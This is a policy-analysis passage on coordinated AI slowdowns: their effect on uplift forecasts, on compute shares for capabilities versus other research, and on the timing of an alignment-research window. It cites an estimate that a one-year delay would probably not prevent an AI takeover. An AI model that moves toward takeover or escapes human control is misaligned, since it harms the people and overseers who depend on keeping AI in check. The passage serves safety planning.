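Forecasts based on uplift usually assume that companies keep going at full speed. The AI Futures Project now states this assumption, and Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if the industry coordinates to slow down. A planner therefore can't compare a reading taken during a slowdown with an earlier trend. Staff could still report rising uplift because their agents keep getting better at the remaining work, even while the company's models improve more slowly.

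A slowdown would also change safety's share of computing power. In an illustrative disclosure by Larsen and Dean, capabilities research gets 64% of a company's computing power and other research gets 4%, or about 6% of the research total. In their slowed-down version, the figures are 19% and 11%, so other research gets 37% of the research total. If other research had stayed at 4% of the company's computing power, its share of the research total would still have risen to 17% because capabilities research shrank.

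Restrictions on one model may barely slow a company. In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, and within a week the computing power for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that total computing power for that work fell by only about 2%. Anyone checking whether a slowdown is real therefore has to look at all of a company's research.

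Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year's delay would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put longer-lasting rules in place.

If companies will accept only a short slowdown, its timing matters. Suppose that at full speed agents would become good at alignment research in 12 months and models would become dangerous in 24, leaving a 12-month window. If companies work at half speed for the next year and then return to full speed, the window opens in month 18 and closes in month 30. It still lasts 12 months, though human researchers get six more months to prepare. If companies instead wait until the window opens in month 12 before spending a year at half speed, it also closes in month 30 but lasts 18 months. To choose the second plan,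 they would need to recognise the opening when it came and be confident they hadn't already missed it.
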